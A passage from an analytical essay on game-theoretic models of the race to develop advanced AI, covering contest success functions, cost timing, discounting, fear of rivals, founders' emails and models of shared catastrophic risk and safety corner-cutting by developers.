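*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) gives this limit. The exponent can be at most about 1.69 when the valuations are 100 and 80, about 1.38 when they are 100 and 50, and 2 when they are equal.

When the exponent is between that limit and 2, the weaker developer sometimes stays out. At an exponent of 2, D always puts in an effort of 40, while E does so four times in five and otherwise stays out. Expected total effort is 72 and D wins 60 percent of the time, as in the all-pay auction. Sahm reports that for two contestants, any exponent above 2 gives the same expected efforts, gains and chances of winning as an all-pay auction. A race can therefore involve some luck without changing these averages. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, finds conditions under which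 every equilibrium of a contest with a little noise has the same expected gains and total effort as an all-pay auction.

Nti found which exponent produces the most effort from two contestants, considering only equilibria in which neither randomizes. Sahm extends the result to all exponents. Total effort rises with the exponent and then falls, and it peaks at a lower exponent when the valuations are further apart. With valuations of 100 and 10, total effort peaks at 10.7 with an exponent of about 0.67. It is 9.1 in the lottery contest and 5.5 in the all-pay auction, where the developer with the lower valuation usually makes no effort and the other can therefore make less. Between two developers, the all-pay auction produces more effort than the lottery contest only if the lower valuation is more than about 41 percent of the higher one.

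The results above assume that the odds of winning depend on the ratio of efforts, so that 20 against 10 is the same as 200 against 100. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* studies contests in which the odds depend on the difference instead. Unless there is very little noise, contestants in equilibrium don't randomize, and at most one of them makes any effort. A developer that spends nothing still has some chance against a rival that spends a little, so it may choose to rely on luck. With very little noise, the outcome again resembles an all-pay auction. Predicting who takes part therefore requires knowing whether the ratio or the difference matters, as well as how noisy AI research is.

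### A limit on the number of participants

In the lottery contest, any number of identical developers can race. With an exponent above 1, this stops being true. A participant must have r(1 − p) no higher than 1 to break even, so its chance of winning must be at least 1 − 1/r. Since the chances add up to 1, there can be at most

r/(r − 1)

participants, even if all the developers are identical. Arnosti and Weinberg prove this limit for every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. It is 21 participants with an exponent of 1.05, 11 with 1.1, five with 1.25 and three with 1.5.

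Slight economies of scale can therefore limit how many developers take part. With an exponent of 1.1, the second unit of speed costs 88 percent as much as the first, a discount that a large buyer of computing power might well get. Differences in how much developers value being first reduce the number further, as they did for F.

### Who gets in first

When the exponent is above 1, the valuations also may not determine who races. Suppose ten identical developers each have a valuation of 100 and the exponent is 1.4. If two of them each exert an effort of 35, both make a profit and none of the others can enter without a loss. The same is true if three each exert an effort of about 31. Any two or three of the ten can therefore be the participants, which gives 165 equilibria. Total effort is 70 with two participants and 93 with three.

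This happens because entering on a small scale no longer works. With economies of scale, a small effort gives a disproportionately small chance of winning, so a newcomer must enter at a substantial speed or not at all. The developers already racing may make that not worthwhile, even for a newcomer that could have stayed in the race had it been there from the start.

The developer that values being first most can even be left out, which never happens in the lottery contest. Arnosti and Weinberg give an example in which an established group of less efficient miners keeps out a more efficient one. If we translate efficiency into valuations and set the exponent to 1.5, three developers who each value being first at 100 and put in effort of 33.3 can keep out a fourth who values it at up to 131.

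*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how this uncertainty arises for any contestant with an exponent above 1. It depends on the sum of all contestants' efforts, each raised to its own exponent. If this total is low enough, the contestant must be taking part, and if the total is high enough, the contestant must be out. In between, either is possible, because the total may or may not include the contestant's own effort. Finding an equilibrium requires choosing which of these undecided contestants race so that everyone's chances of winning add up to exactly 1.

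He and colleagues prove that deciding whether any equilibrium without randomizing exists is NP-complete when many contestants have exponents between 1 and 2. No known method for such problems stays fast as the number of contestants grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a version of the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target. An approximate equilibrium is easier to find. A reasonably fast method can find efforts at which no contestant could gain more than a small amount by changing their own effort, though it slows down as that amount shrinks.

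The difficulty hardly matters for AI, because twelve developers form only 4,096 possible sets of participants and a computer can check them all. Several sets may pass the check, which is a larger problem for forecasting. A forecaster would then need to know who started first or whom the others expect to race, as well as how much each developer values winning.

### Barring the keenest developer

*Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) applies the exclusion principle of all-pay auctions to politics. A politician who wants to raise as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the ones who value the political prize most.

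Suppose three developers value being first at 100, 50 and 48. In the all-pay auction, the third stays out, the second makes no effort half the time, and expected total effort is 37.5. If the first developer is barred, the other two are almost evenly matched. The third developer then makes no effort only 4 percent of the time, and expected total effort rises to about 47.

In the lottery contest, the same ban cuts total effort from 39.3 to 24.5. All three developers, including the one who values being first at 48, already take part before the ban, so it removes a large contribution without bringing in anyone new. The remaining two face less competition and do not make up the difference.

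The exclusion principle also depends on whether the organizer can favor some contestants over others. Gale and Stegeman consider a seller who requires the strongest bidder to beat the others by a set margin. With valuations of 100, 50 and 48, the strongest bidder would add the margin to its usual bid, and the seller could raise expected revenue from 37.5 to nearly 87.5 without barring anyone. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* finds that the principle becomes obsolete if the organizer can favor particular contestants. A technology race usually has no organizer who can do this, although a government that awards a contract may come close.

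### Why more effort may not mean an earlier date

In the basic race, the expected wait is one divided by the total speed, however that speed is divided among the developers. This formula does not hold in an all-pay auction, where the losers' work does not bring the finish closer. For example, if every developer needs the same known amount of work and finishes after 100/x years at a speed of x, the finish date depends only on the fastest developer's speed.

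For D and E, expected total effort is 72, but the faster of the two runs at only 50.7 on average. In half of races the technology arrives within 1.9 years, but in about 4 percent neither developer runs faster than 10, and the wait is longer than ten years. Very low speeds are common enough to make the average wait infinite. This result comes from assuming that a late win is worth as much as an early one, which few real developers would accept.

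Barring the keenest developer in the example above raises total effort by 25 percent, but it raises the expected speed of the faster participant by only 9 percent, from 29.2 to 31.7.

If the exponent reflects economies of scale, every developer's attempts still count toward an early finish, but the total rate of attempts also depends on how the spending is divided. With an exponent of 1.4, one developer that spends 50 makes attempts 2.5 times as fast as ten developers that spend 5 each, combined. A race with the same total spending could thus finish much sooner with fewer developers.

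### Which exponent fits AI research

How strongly effort decides the winner probably depends on what the developers are racing for. If the goal needs an idea that nobody has had yet, finishing dates may vary as widely as in the race of random attempts, and luck alone would give an exponent near 1. If a known method needs only more computing power, developers can predict the work fairly well, and the exponent could be much higher. Returns to scale could raise the exponent, because large companies buy chips more cheaply, or lower it, because a second team often repeats what the first has done.

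One could estimate the exponent from how often the bigger spender won past races. A laboratory that spends twice as much as its rival should finish first 67 percent of the time with an exponent of 1, 80 percent with 2 and 97 percent with 5. Distinguishing an exponent of 1 from an exponent of 2 would take about 70 independent races, but AI milestones are far from independent, since laboratories learn from one another and an early lead attracts money for the next round.

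Differences in skill also make it hard to measure how much effort matters. Bastani and colleagues prove that two contestants with the same prize and costs can exert equal effort in equilibrium even if one is likely to be more skilled. Extra effort changes the result only when the race is close. At equal effort, the race is close only when the contestants' skills turn out to be equal, so both have the same reason to try harder. A laboratory that keeps winning on the same budget as its rival may therefore be more skilled rather than luckier, and a study that ignored skill would misjudge the effect of effort. Bastani and colleagues also find that with other distributions of skill, adding contestants or making them more unequal can raise individual effort, contrary to the usual results.

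The number of participants is another kind of evidence about the exponent. If five developers steadily race for the same prize and all at least break even on average, the exponent can be at most 1.25. If one of them has only a 5 percent chance of winning, the limit falls to about 1.05. The inference fails if the weakest developer overestimates its chances or would profit from coming second, so estimating the exponent this way requires knowing why that developer is racing.

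## When costs are paid, how much delay matters and what developers aim at

In the basic race, G stays out because D, E and F are too fast for it. This happens only because G has to pay for its speed before the race starts. If G could pay as it went and stop paying once somebody won, it would race, and so would H, which values being first least.

### Paying as the race goes on

Unlike Loury's firms, Lee and Wilde's keep paying during the race, in addition to a fixed cost at the start. Leaving out the fixed cost for now, we assume that a developer with speed x pays c(x) per unit of time while the race is open. Developers discount the future at rate r, so a payment at time t counts for e^(−rt) times as much as a payment today.

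Since the race is still open at time t with probability e^(−Xt), adding up the discounted running costs over all moments gives c(x)/(r + X), and adding up the discounted chances of winning the prize gives vx/(r + X). The developer's expected gain is therefore

(vx − c(x))/(r + X).

Raising speed from zero to a small x adds about (v − c′(0))x to the numerator of this fraction, where c′(0) is the cost per unit of that first bit of speed. The rivals' speed appears only in the denominator, so it affects the size of the developer's gain or loss but not its sign. The developer therefore takes part if v is greater than c′(0), however fast its rivals are.

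Speed is the number of attempts per unit of time, so c′(0) is the cost of a single attempt for a very slow developer. With running costs, a developer makes an attempt only while the prize is still available, and in the basic race every attempt succeeds. Faster rivals leave less time for attempts, but they don't make any single attempt less worthwhile. With advance costs, a developer also pays for attempts it never makes because a rival wins first.

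This race has an equilibrium only if running costs rise faster than speed. If every attempt cost the same, any developer that wanted to race would want to race infinitely fast. Suppose instead that the running cost c(x) is x²/2 and nobody discounts the future. Then D, E, F, G and H, who value being first at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, all take part, at speeds of about 81, 68, 53, 37 and 19. D wins 31 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in the basic race, and H wins 7 percent of the time. The speeds in the two races aren't comparable because the costs are different.

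Running costs also change how developers respond to one another. A developer that wins gets v but gives up W, its expected gain from continuing the race, so it adds speed until one more attempt would cost v − W. Faster rivals reduce W, which makes the developer speed up. If all developers have a valuation of 100, each runs at 66.7 when there are two and 94.7 when there are ten. With advance costs, these speeds are 25 and 9.

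Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their speed during the race and found the same response to extra rivals when the winner's patent gives complete protection. Reinganum's firms also speed up as time passes. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, traces this to the model's assumptions that the race has a final date and that firms discount their costs but not their rewards. Without these assumptions, firms keep a constant speed.

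The fixed cost in Lee and Wilde's model lets rivals keep a developer out. In the race above, H's expected gain is about 0.8 and G's is about 3, so a start-up cost of 2 would keep H out while the other four still raced. If n identical developers each value winning at 100, each expects to gain 100/(2n − 1) with these running costs and 100/n² with advance costs. Up to five developers could therefore recover a start-up cost of 10 in the first case, and up to three in the second.

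### When losers can copy the winner

In a race with running costs, fast rivals can keep a developer out even if there is no fixed cost, as long as losers also get a reward. Doraszelski argues that they often do, because patents protect inventions poorly and losers can imitate the winner.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a developer and losing is worth 70, because it can copy the winner's work. Its first attempts would cost 40 each, and its discount rate is 10. Its valuation is 30, less than the cost of an attempt, so it would rather copy than race if it could copy immediately. But it can copy only after another developer succeeds, so it races if the others' total speed is below 60 and stays out if it is above 60. If losing were worth less than 60, its valuation would exceed the cost of an attempt and it would race whatever the others did.

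Doraszelski analyzes a race between two identical firms with running costs and an interest rate of 5 percent. If the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, the expected wait is about three years. The firms would be jointly better off if they both slowed down, to an expected wait of 5.9 years. If the loser can copy at once and for free, so that both firms get 0.23, the expected wait is 6.9 years, and the firms would be better off if they both sped up, to an expected wait of 3.9 years.

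In general, a faster rival makes a firm speed up if losing is worth less than continuing the race, and slow down if losing is worth more. For an AI company that could build a similar model a few months after the leader, losing may be worth a lot. Such a company may place a low value on being first, even when the market for the technology is enormous.

### Data centers, training runs and salaries

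Real developers pay some costs in advance and others as they go. If a unit of speed costs s in advance as well as the running cost, a developer takes part when

v > c′(0) + s(r + the others' total speed).

Rivals' speed matters only to the extent that speed has an upfront cost. For example, if G's rivals have a total speed of 51.1, each of G's attempts costs 10, and nobody discounts the future, G races when s is below about 0.59.

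Whether a cost counts as advance or running depends on whether the developer could stop paying if somebody else won, not on when payments are due. A ten-year lease on a data center is an advance cost even if the rent is due every month. If a company buys a data center for 100 and could sell it for 80 after losing, its advance cost is only about 20, plus wear and interest while it uses the building.

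The resale value could depend on who wins. If the winner's AI makes computing power more valuable, a loser could recover most of what it spent on chips, or even sell them at a profit. If the winner needs far fewer chips than expected, the loser's data centers might be worth little. A developer that expects the second outcome has more reason to stay out of a fast race.

If the race takes many training runs, spending on them is mostly a running cost, because a developer can cancel the runs it has not yet started. If one very large run would settle the race, its cost would be closer to an advance payment, because a developer would have to commit most of the money before learning whether a rival had succeeded. Salaries are also running costs, except for signing bonuses and guaranteed contracts.

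A company that rents computing power by the hour is therefore harder to keep out with speed alone than one that has to build its own data centers. It still needs a team and enough computing power for a first serious attempt, and the size of that initial investment probably matters more than how fast its rivals are.

Advance spending can also discourage rivals if they see it in time, and a half-built data center is easier to see than a research budget. In the contests that Hinnosaar studied, players whose effort is visible to later players spend more to make those players spend less.

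### When a late win is worth less

If developers pay in advance, as in the basic race, but discount the future at a rate r, a developer's expected gain is

vx/(r + X) − x.

When developers discount the future at rate r, a developer takes part only if its valuation is greater than r plus the total speed of the others. Discounting has the same effect on this decision as an extra rival that always runs at speed r. A constant risk that the prize will disappear, for instance because a government bans the technology, also acts like an extra rival.

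Discounting also makes it possible for a single developer to race, because slowing down now has a cost. An extra unit of speed is worth vr/(r + x)² to a developer alone at speed x. This equals the unit's cost of 1 when

x = √(rv) − r.

With a valuation of 100, the developer runs at 9 if the discount rate is 1, at 25 if the rate is 25, and at 16 if the rate is 64. At a rate of 100 or more, it doesn't race at all. A very patient developer has little reason to hurry, while a very impatient one places little value on even a fairly early win.

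A second developer stays out if its valuation v₂ is no more than r plus the first developer's speed. Since the first developer, with valuation v₁, runs at √(r·v₁) − r, the condition is

v₂ ≤ √(r·v₁).

Suppose the valuations are 100 and 60 and the discount rate is 40. Only the first developer races, at a speed of 23.2, because the second would need a valuation above 63.2 to join. If speeds are in attempts per century, the expected wait is 4.3 years. Without discounting, both would race at a total speed of 37.5, and the expected wait would be 2.7 years. The technology arrives later when both developers care more about getting it early, because a prize they expect to wait for is then worth less to them. If the first developer left and the discount rate were still 40, the second would race alone at a speed of 9, and the expected wait would be 11 years.

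A discount rate of 40 per century is about 40 percent a year, so a prize loses a third of its value if it comes a year later. That is very high for interest alone, though it might be reasonable if AI systems go out of date quickly. At 10 percent a year, a second developer would stay out only if its valuation were below 31.6.

Ordinary interest rates can also keep a developer out of the race if the technology is harder to build. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a developer's expected gain becomes vx/(10r + X) − x, so a discount rate of 4 percent a year has the same effect on the two developers as 40 percent did before. Again only one of them races, at a speed of 23.2, but the expected wait is now 43 years. So discounting keeps developers out mainly when the technology is far off.

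The important quantity is the ratio of the discount rate to the number of successes that a unit of spending buys. Delbono and Denicolò find in *Races of Research and Development between Firms with Different Incentives to Innovate* that this ratio may also help determine which of two firms is more likely to win.

### Teams that want to win more than they want profit

Naudé and Dimitri changed what developers aim at. Their teams are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, which they assume would dominate all earlier AI. If two teams invest x₁ and x₂, the first team's chance of winning is

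a · x₁/(b + x₁ + x₂),

and the formula for the second team has the same form. Each team has its own values of a and b. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows. The number b measures the difficulty of the research. When b is above zero, a team can fail even if nobody else is trying, and there is always some chance that nobody succeeds. Winning is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs the team c.

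Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without losing money on average. A team that invests x breaks even if a/(b + X) is at least c, where X is the total investment. It therefore keeps investing until the total reaches

a/c − b,

which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. If the other team's investment has already reached this level, it invests nothing.

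Suppose a is 1 and b is 40 for both teams, and c is 0.01 for the first and 0.0125 for the second. The values of a/c are then 100 and 80, and the competition coefficients are 60 and 40. The first team wants to invest more whenever total investment is below 60, and the second would lose money whenever it is above 40, so the first invests 60 and the second invests nothing. Naudé and Dimitri prove that, with any number of teams, only the team with the highest coefficient invests, unless several tie for the highest, in which case they can divide the investment among themselves in any way.

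A team's expected profit has the same form as a discounting developer's expected gain. Dividing the profit by c gives (a/c) · x/(b + X) − x, with a/c in place of v and b in place of r. Here b represents the chance of failing, while r represents the loss of value from waiting, but both reduce the value of racing in the same way. A discounting developer that maximizes its profit would never invest as much as these teams do, because it stops when the last unit of investment only just pays for itself. Naudé and Dimitri's teams continue until the average unit only just pays for itself, so the winning team makes no expected profit even though it has no competitors.

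They also consider a leading team that maximizes its expected profit while the second team still maximizes its chance of winning. In the example, the leader would invest only 23.2 if it were alone, by the same calculation as for the sole developer above. This is low enough for the second team to invest too, and in equilibrium the leader invests 16 and the second team 24. The table also includes the case where both maximize profit.

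| What the teams maximize | First team | Second team | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both their chance of winning | invests 60, wins 60% | stays out | 40% |
| First its profit, second its chance of winning | invests 16, wins 20% | invests 24, wins 30% | 50% |
| Both their profit | invests 21.0, wins 30% | invests 8.8, wins 13% | 57% |

In the middle row, the team with the higher costs is more likely to win. A developer's share of total spending can therefore reflect its aims as much as its ability.

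In Naudé and Dimitri's model, there are fewer competitors when the most competitive firm aims for success instead of profit. A leader that wants profit holds back, which lets in a second team that a leader set on winning would keep out. Proposition 2 and the table both show this, but Naudé and Dimitri write the opposite when they introduce the model.

### A prize for a lesser invention

Naudé and Dimitri also add a second prize for a team that builds something useful but falls short of AGI. It is worth α, which is less than 1, and a team's chance of getting it is d · x/(b + X). This changes the competition coefficient to

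(a + αd)/c − b.

Suppose a = 0.4, c = 0.004 and b = 40, which gives a coefficient of 60. A second prize with α = 0.4 and d = 0.5 raises the coefficient to 110. The leading team then invests 110, and its chance of building AGI rises from 24 percent to 29 percent. Naudé and Dimitri's formula for this chance gives 44 percent because it counts the expected value of the second prize as an extra chance of AGI.

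They suggest that a second prize would also bring in more competitors. In their model it doesn't, because only the team with the highest coefficient takes part, with or without the second prize. The prize could change which team that is, or bring in one team where none would otherwise take part.

A team has to invest to get this second prize, so the prize makes racing more attractive. For example, an AI company that earns money from an unfinished system has a reason to speed up. The copying Doraszelski describes has the opposite effect, because a firm can copy without having tried to win. An AI company that expects to copy the leader therefore has a reason to wait.

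### Would difficulty keep the number of teams small?

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, greater difficulty changes the number of teams only when it becomes so great that nobody races, even though they expect few teams because AGI is hard to build. If the difficulty, b, is the same for all teams, raising it lowers every competition coefficient by the same amount and leaves the same team in front. With a/c at 100 and 80, only the first team races, whether b is 40 or zero. At zero, the first team's investment is no longer a single amount but can be anything from 80 to 100, and any of these amounts keeps the second team out.

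Their conclusion works better for developers that maximize profit and pay in advance. Among developers D to H, with a discount rate of 4 percent a year, D, E and F race if every attempt succeeds. Fewer race as the technology gets harder. F drops out when about one attempt in five succeeds, E when one in 16 does, and D when one in 25 does.

As evidence, Naudé and Dimitri note that three companies, Amazon, IBM and Google, dominated US patent applications in fields such as machine learning, and they estimate that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI. They acknowledge that the patent figures leave out Chinese companies. A small number of teams fits their general conclusion but doesn't fit the model very well, because the model allows more than one team only if their coefficients are exactly equal. One would expect a race between several unequal companies if at least the leader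 cared about profit.

A very strong desire to win has almost the same effect as Naudé and Dimitri's aim. With D's valuation at 4,000 in the basic race, E wins only about 2 percent of the time. To exclude E completely, D would have to be willing to give up any amount of profit for the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

The exclusion also requires teams to pay in advance. With running costs, a team breaks even if vx is at least c(x), however fast the other teams go. If c(x) is x²/2, a team that wants to win as often as possible without losing money runs at 2v. Teams with valuations of 100 and 80 would run at 200 and 160, and neither could push the other out.

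A rival also can't push out a team that doesn't have to break even. A government with a fixed AI budget whose only aim is to win would spend all of it however fast the others were, and so would a company whose founder was willing to lose the money. The size of the budget determines how fast such developers go, and comparing the prize with the cost of competing won't predict whether they take part.

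## Valuing first place because a rival would otherwise have it

A government that spends its whole AI budget on winning may care more about keeping the technology from another country than about having it. How much it values being first is the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, so a worse defeat raises that value just as a bigger prize does. How bad a defeat is can depend on which rival wins.

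### How fear enters a valuation

Suppose a new developer, J, gets w if it wins and some other amount, possibly negative, for each rival that might win instead. If the rivals' speeds add up to Y and J runs at speed x, J wins with chance x/(x + Y). If J loses, each rival's chance of being the winner is that rival's share of Y. Let L be J's average outcome from losing, weighted by those shares. J's expected result is then

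L + (w − L) · x/(x + Y) − x.

J can't change L, because its speed reduces every rival's chance of winning by the same proportion. It can only change its chance of getting w instead of L. So w − L, J's *effective valuation*, replaces v in the basic race, and J takes part if w − L is greater than Y. The effective valuation is the value to J of winning minus the average value to J of a rival's win, with each rival weighted by its share of the rivals' total speed.

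When only D and E race, at valuations of 100 and 80, the total speed is 44.4 and D supplies 56 percent of it. J values its own win at 30, so it would stay out if it cared only about the prize. But J values a win by D at −60 and a win by E at zero. Its average outcome from losing is −33, which raises its effective valuation to about 63, so it enters.

Total speed rises to 52.7, and the expected wait falls from 2.3 years to 1.9. J wins 19 percent of the time. Those wins are worth 5.6 to J on average, but J spends 9.9 on speed. It accepts this loss because its entry cuts D's chance of winning from 56 to 47 percent. J's expected result improves only from −33.3 to −32.6.

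J would enter if it valued a win by D at less than −26. Goodwill toward a rival discourages entry. If J valued its own win at 60 and a win by E at 40, and was indifferent to a win by D, its effective valuation would be 42 and it would stay out.

Fear of a minor participant has little effect on a developer's decision to enter. Suppose another developer, K, also values its own win at 30 and fears only J, which supplies 19 percent of the speed. K would enter only if it valued a win by J at −122 or worse.

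When two developers fear each other, the race can have more than one equilibrium, because whether one races can depend on whether it expects the other to. Suppose J and K each value their own win at 30 and the other's at −200, and do not care whether D or E wins. If both stay out, neither has a reason to enter, because 30 is less than 44.4. If both race, each has an effective valuation of 230, and their total speed of 115 keeps out D and E. Each then has an expected result of −142.5, compared with zero if both had stayed out.

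### What founders have said

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he said, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He was comparing a new laboratory with Google winning the race, rather than with a world that had no AI.

More messages came out when Musk sued Altman and OpenAI. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a 2015 email in which Musk contrasted the planned laboratory with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." In September 2017, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship." For the same reason, they objected to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator. In a February 2023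 text to Musk, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped keep Google or anyone else from gaining unilateral control.

These messages are good evidence that the founders thought about who would win if they didn't, since most were private and written years before the lawsuit. But they became public through a dispute in which the founders' motives were at issue. Musk sought more than $130 billion and alleged that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the company's founding mission (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that doesn't settle what the founders wanted in 2015.

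Some of the statements also had other purposes. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent. Brockman and Sutskever complained in 2017 that Altman's stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. When Musk warned in January 2018 that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance," he could have been expressing fear of Google's power, ordinary commercial rivalry or both.

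The messages can't show how much difference fear made, because at a given moment J behaves exactly like a developer that has the same effective valuation but cares only about the prize. If D left the race, J would slow down from 9.9 to 6.0 because the rival it fears would be gone, while the developer that cares only about the prize would speed up from 9.9 to 16 because winning would be easier.

Musk's conduct is a rough test of this kind. Field describes a September 2017 email in which Musk refused to keep funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Four months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. Someone who funded OpenAI only out of fear of Google would have had more reason to pay as Google pulled ahead, unless the money seemed too little to matter. Musk evidently also cared about controlling OpenAI.

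### A catastrophe that harms every developer

A developer may also fear that the technology itself will cause a disaster. Suppose a catastrophe follows with probability q whoever wins, destroys the prize and does harm h to each developer. A developer that gets w from a safe win and nothing from a rival's safe win then has

(1 − q)w − qh if it wins, and −qh if it loses.

The difference is (1 − q)w. The harm cancels out, so it doesn't affect the decision to race. The probability of a catastrophe, q, still matters because a catastrophe would destroy the prize. If q is 10 percent, the valuations of D and E fall from 100 and 80 to 90 and 72, and the total speed falls from 44.4 to 40, whether the harm is 2,000 or 2 million.

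The harm counts in full if nobody else would build the technology. With a harm of 2,000, winning is worth 90 − 200 = −110 to D. That is better than losing (−200) but worse than the zero D gets if nobody builds. The same is true for E. So nobody racing is now an equilibrium, which was impossible in the basic race. This equilibrium exists here whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 4.8 percent.

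A similar question came up during the Second World War, when physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million. Such a limit makes sense only if Germany might not have set off a bomb itself, because if Germany was certain to, the danger would have existed anyway. According to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, the same worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

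The equilibrium in which nobody races is fragile if developers don't mind waiting. If E ran at a speed of only 0.1, it would take a thousand years on average to finish, but D would still respond with a speed of 2.9, because E would otherwise win eventually.

Discounting changes this, because it gives D a reason to postpone the catastrophe as well as the prize. If D discounts the future at rate r and E runs at speed y, D's first bit of speed is worth

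(90y − 110r)/(r + y)²

per unit. The 90 is D's gain from winning in E's place, and the 110 is its loss from bringing about a finish that would otherwise have come later or not at all. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, D joins only if E's speed is between 6 and 76. Below 6, E would take more than about 17 years on average, and D prefers to leave the catastrophe that far off. Above 76, E is simply too fast.

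The size of the harm now matters too. If it exceeds about 5,060, roughly 50 times D's prize, D stays out however fast E is. The harm therefore cancels out exactly only if racing doesn't bring the catastrophe closer or make it more likely. The AI labs in Gan's model also hold back somewhat, because each counts its share of the danger its own speed adds.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which shared harm cancels out. Two players are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, and the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, both players suffer the same harm h.

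The leader's payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)h − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)h. The harm appears in both, so a player prefers leading to following whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π).

Deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)h)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 0.8, the harm is 100 and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following when V is above 12.5, but expects a net gain from deploying only when V is above 37.5. At V = 30, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each player wants to deploy first even though both expect to lose by it. Raising the harm to 1,000 would widen the region without deterring anyone, because the upper limit would rise to 262.5 while the lower one stayed at 12.5.

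The most important premise is that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the harm outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race has already begun. Whether the harm deters a player therefore depends largely on whether that player can still expect its rival to stop.

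The model also depends on the rival deploying at once and no more safely. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, so if a player waits, its rival might also use the extra time to make its AI safer. In the example at V = 30, leading is better than following by 14. With a harm of 1,000, that advantage would vanish if waiting made the rival's AI just 1.4 percentage points safer.

The winner must also take nearly everything. With a harm of 100, the region disappears if the follower gets 40 percent of the value. And the harm must be the same for both players, which Tan acknowledges may not be true in practice.

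Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot," would not slow the race. That follows if the disaster only persuades people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But if it also lowered their estimate of the probability that AGI would be safe, say from 0.8 to 0.5, the value needed to make leading attractive would rise from 12.5 to 20.

As evidence, Tan points out that the AI race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of extinction. Developers caught in a suicide region would behave this way, but so would developers who thought the warnings were exaggerated.

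In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result by letting firms slow down at any time. The danger in their model depends on how far the more capable of two firms is ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

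Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both go no faster than safety work allows. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, both firms are better off going at the slower pace. In this case, a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival overtakes it, and the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Neither firm is bound to cause the harm, so it doesn't cancel out.

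In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Developers who would rather race than lose, but would prefer that nobody raced, would voice such support, and so would a company that wanted its rivals to slow down. While no agreement exists, voicing support doesn't commit a company to slowing down itself.

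### Winning by cutting corners

Armstrong and colleagues had already combined fear of a rival with fear of a disaster in a 2013 model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team finds a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

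If all teams are equally safe, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the valuation of being first is es. Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which is one of three cases that Armstrong and colleagues solve. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which is worth es/μ per unit of safety given up. But if the team was going to win anyway, which happens with chance 1/n, it has made its own AI more dangerous. That costs 1/n per unit. The two balance when

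s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ at 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If the enmity is 0.5, two teams are completely safe, while five still have a 60 percent risk.

Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and the enmity is 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 19 percent for two teams and 44 percent for five when μ is 2. When μ is 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five, because at that value only the less capable teams cut corners, and the most capable of five teams is rarely one of them.

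*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) later applied the idea of enmity to two states. It also considered how much each state knows about the technology and how much performance it must give up for safety.

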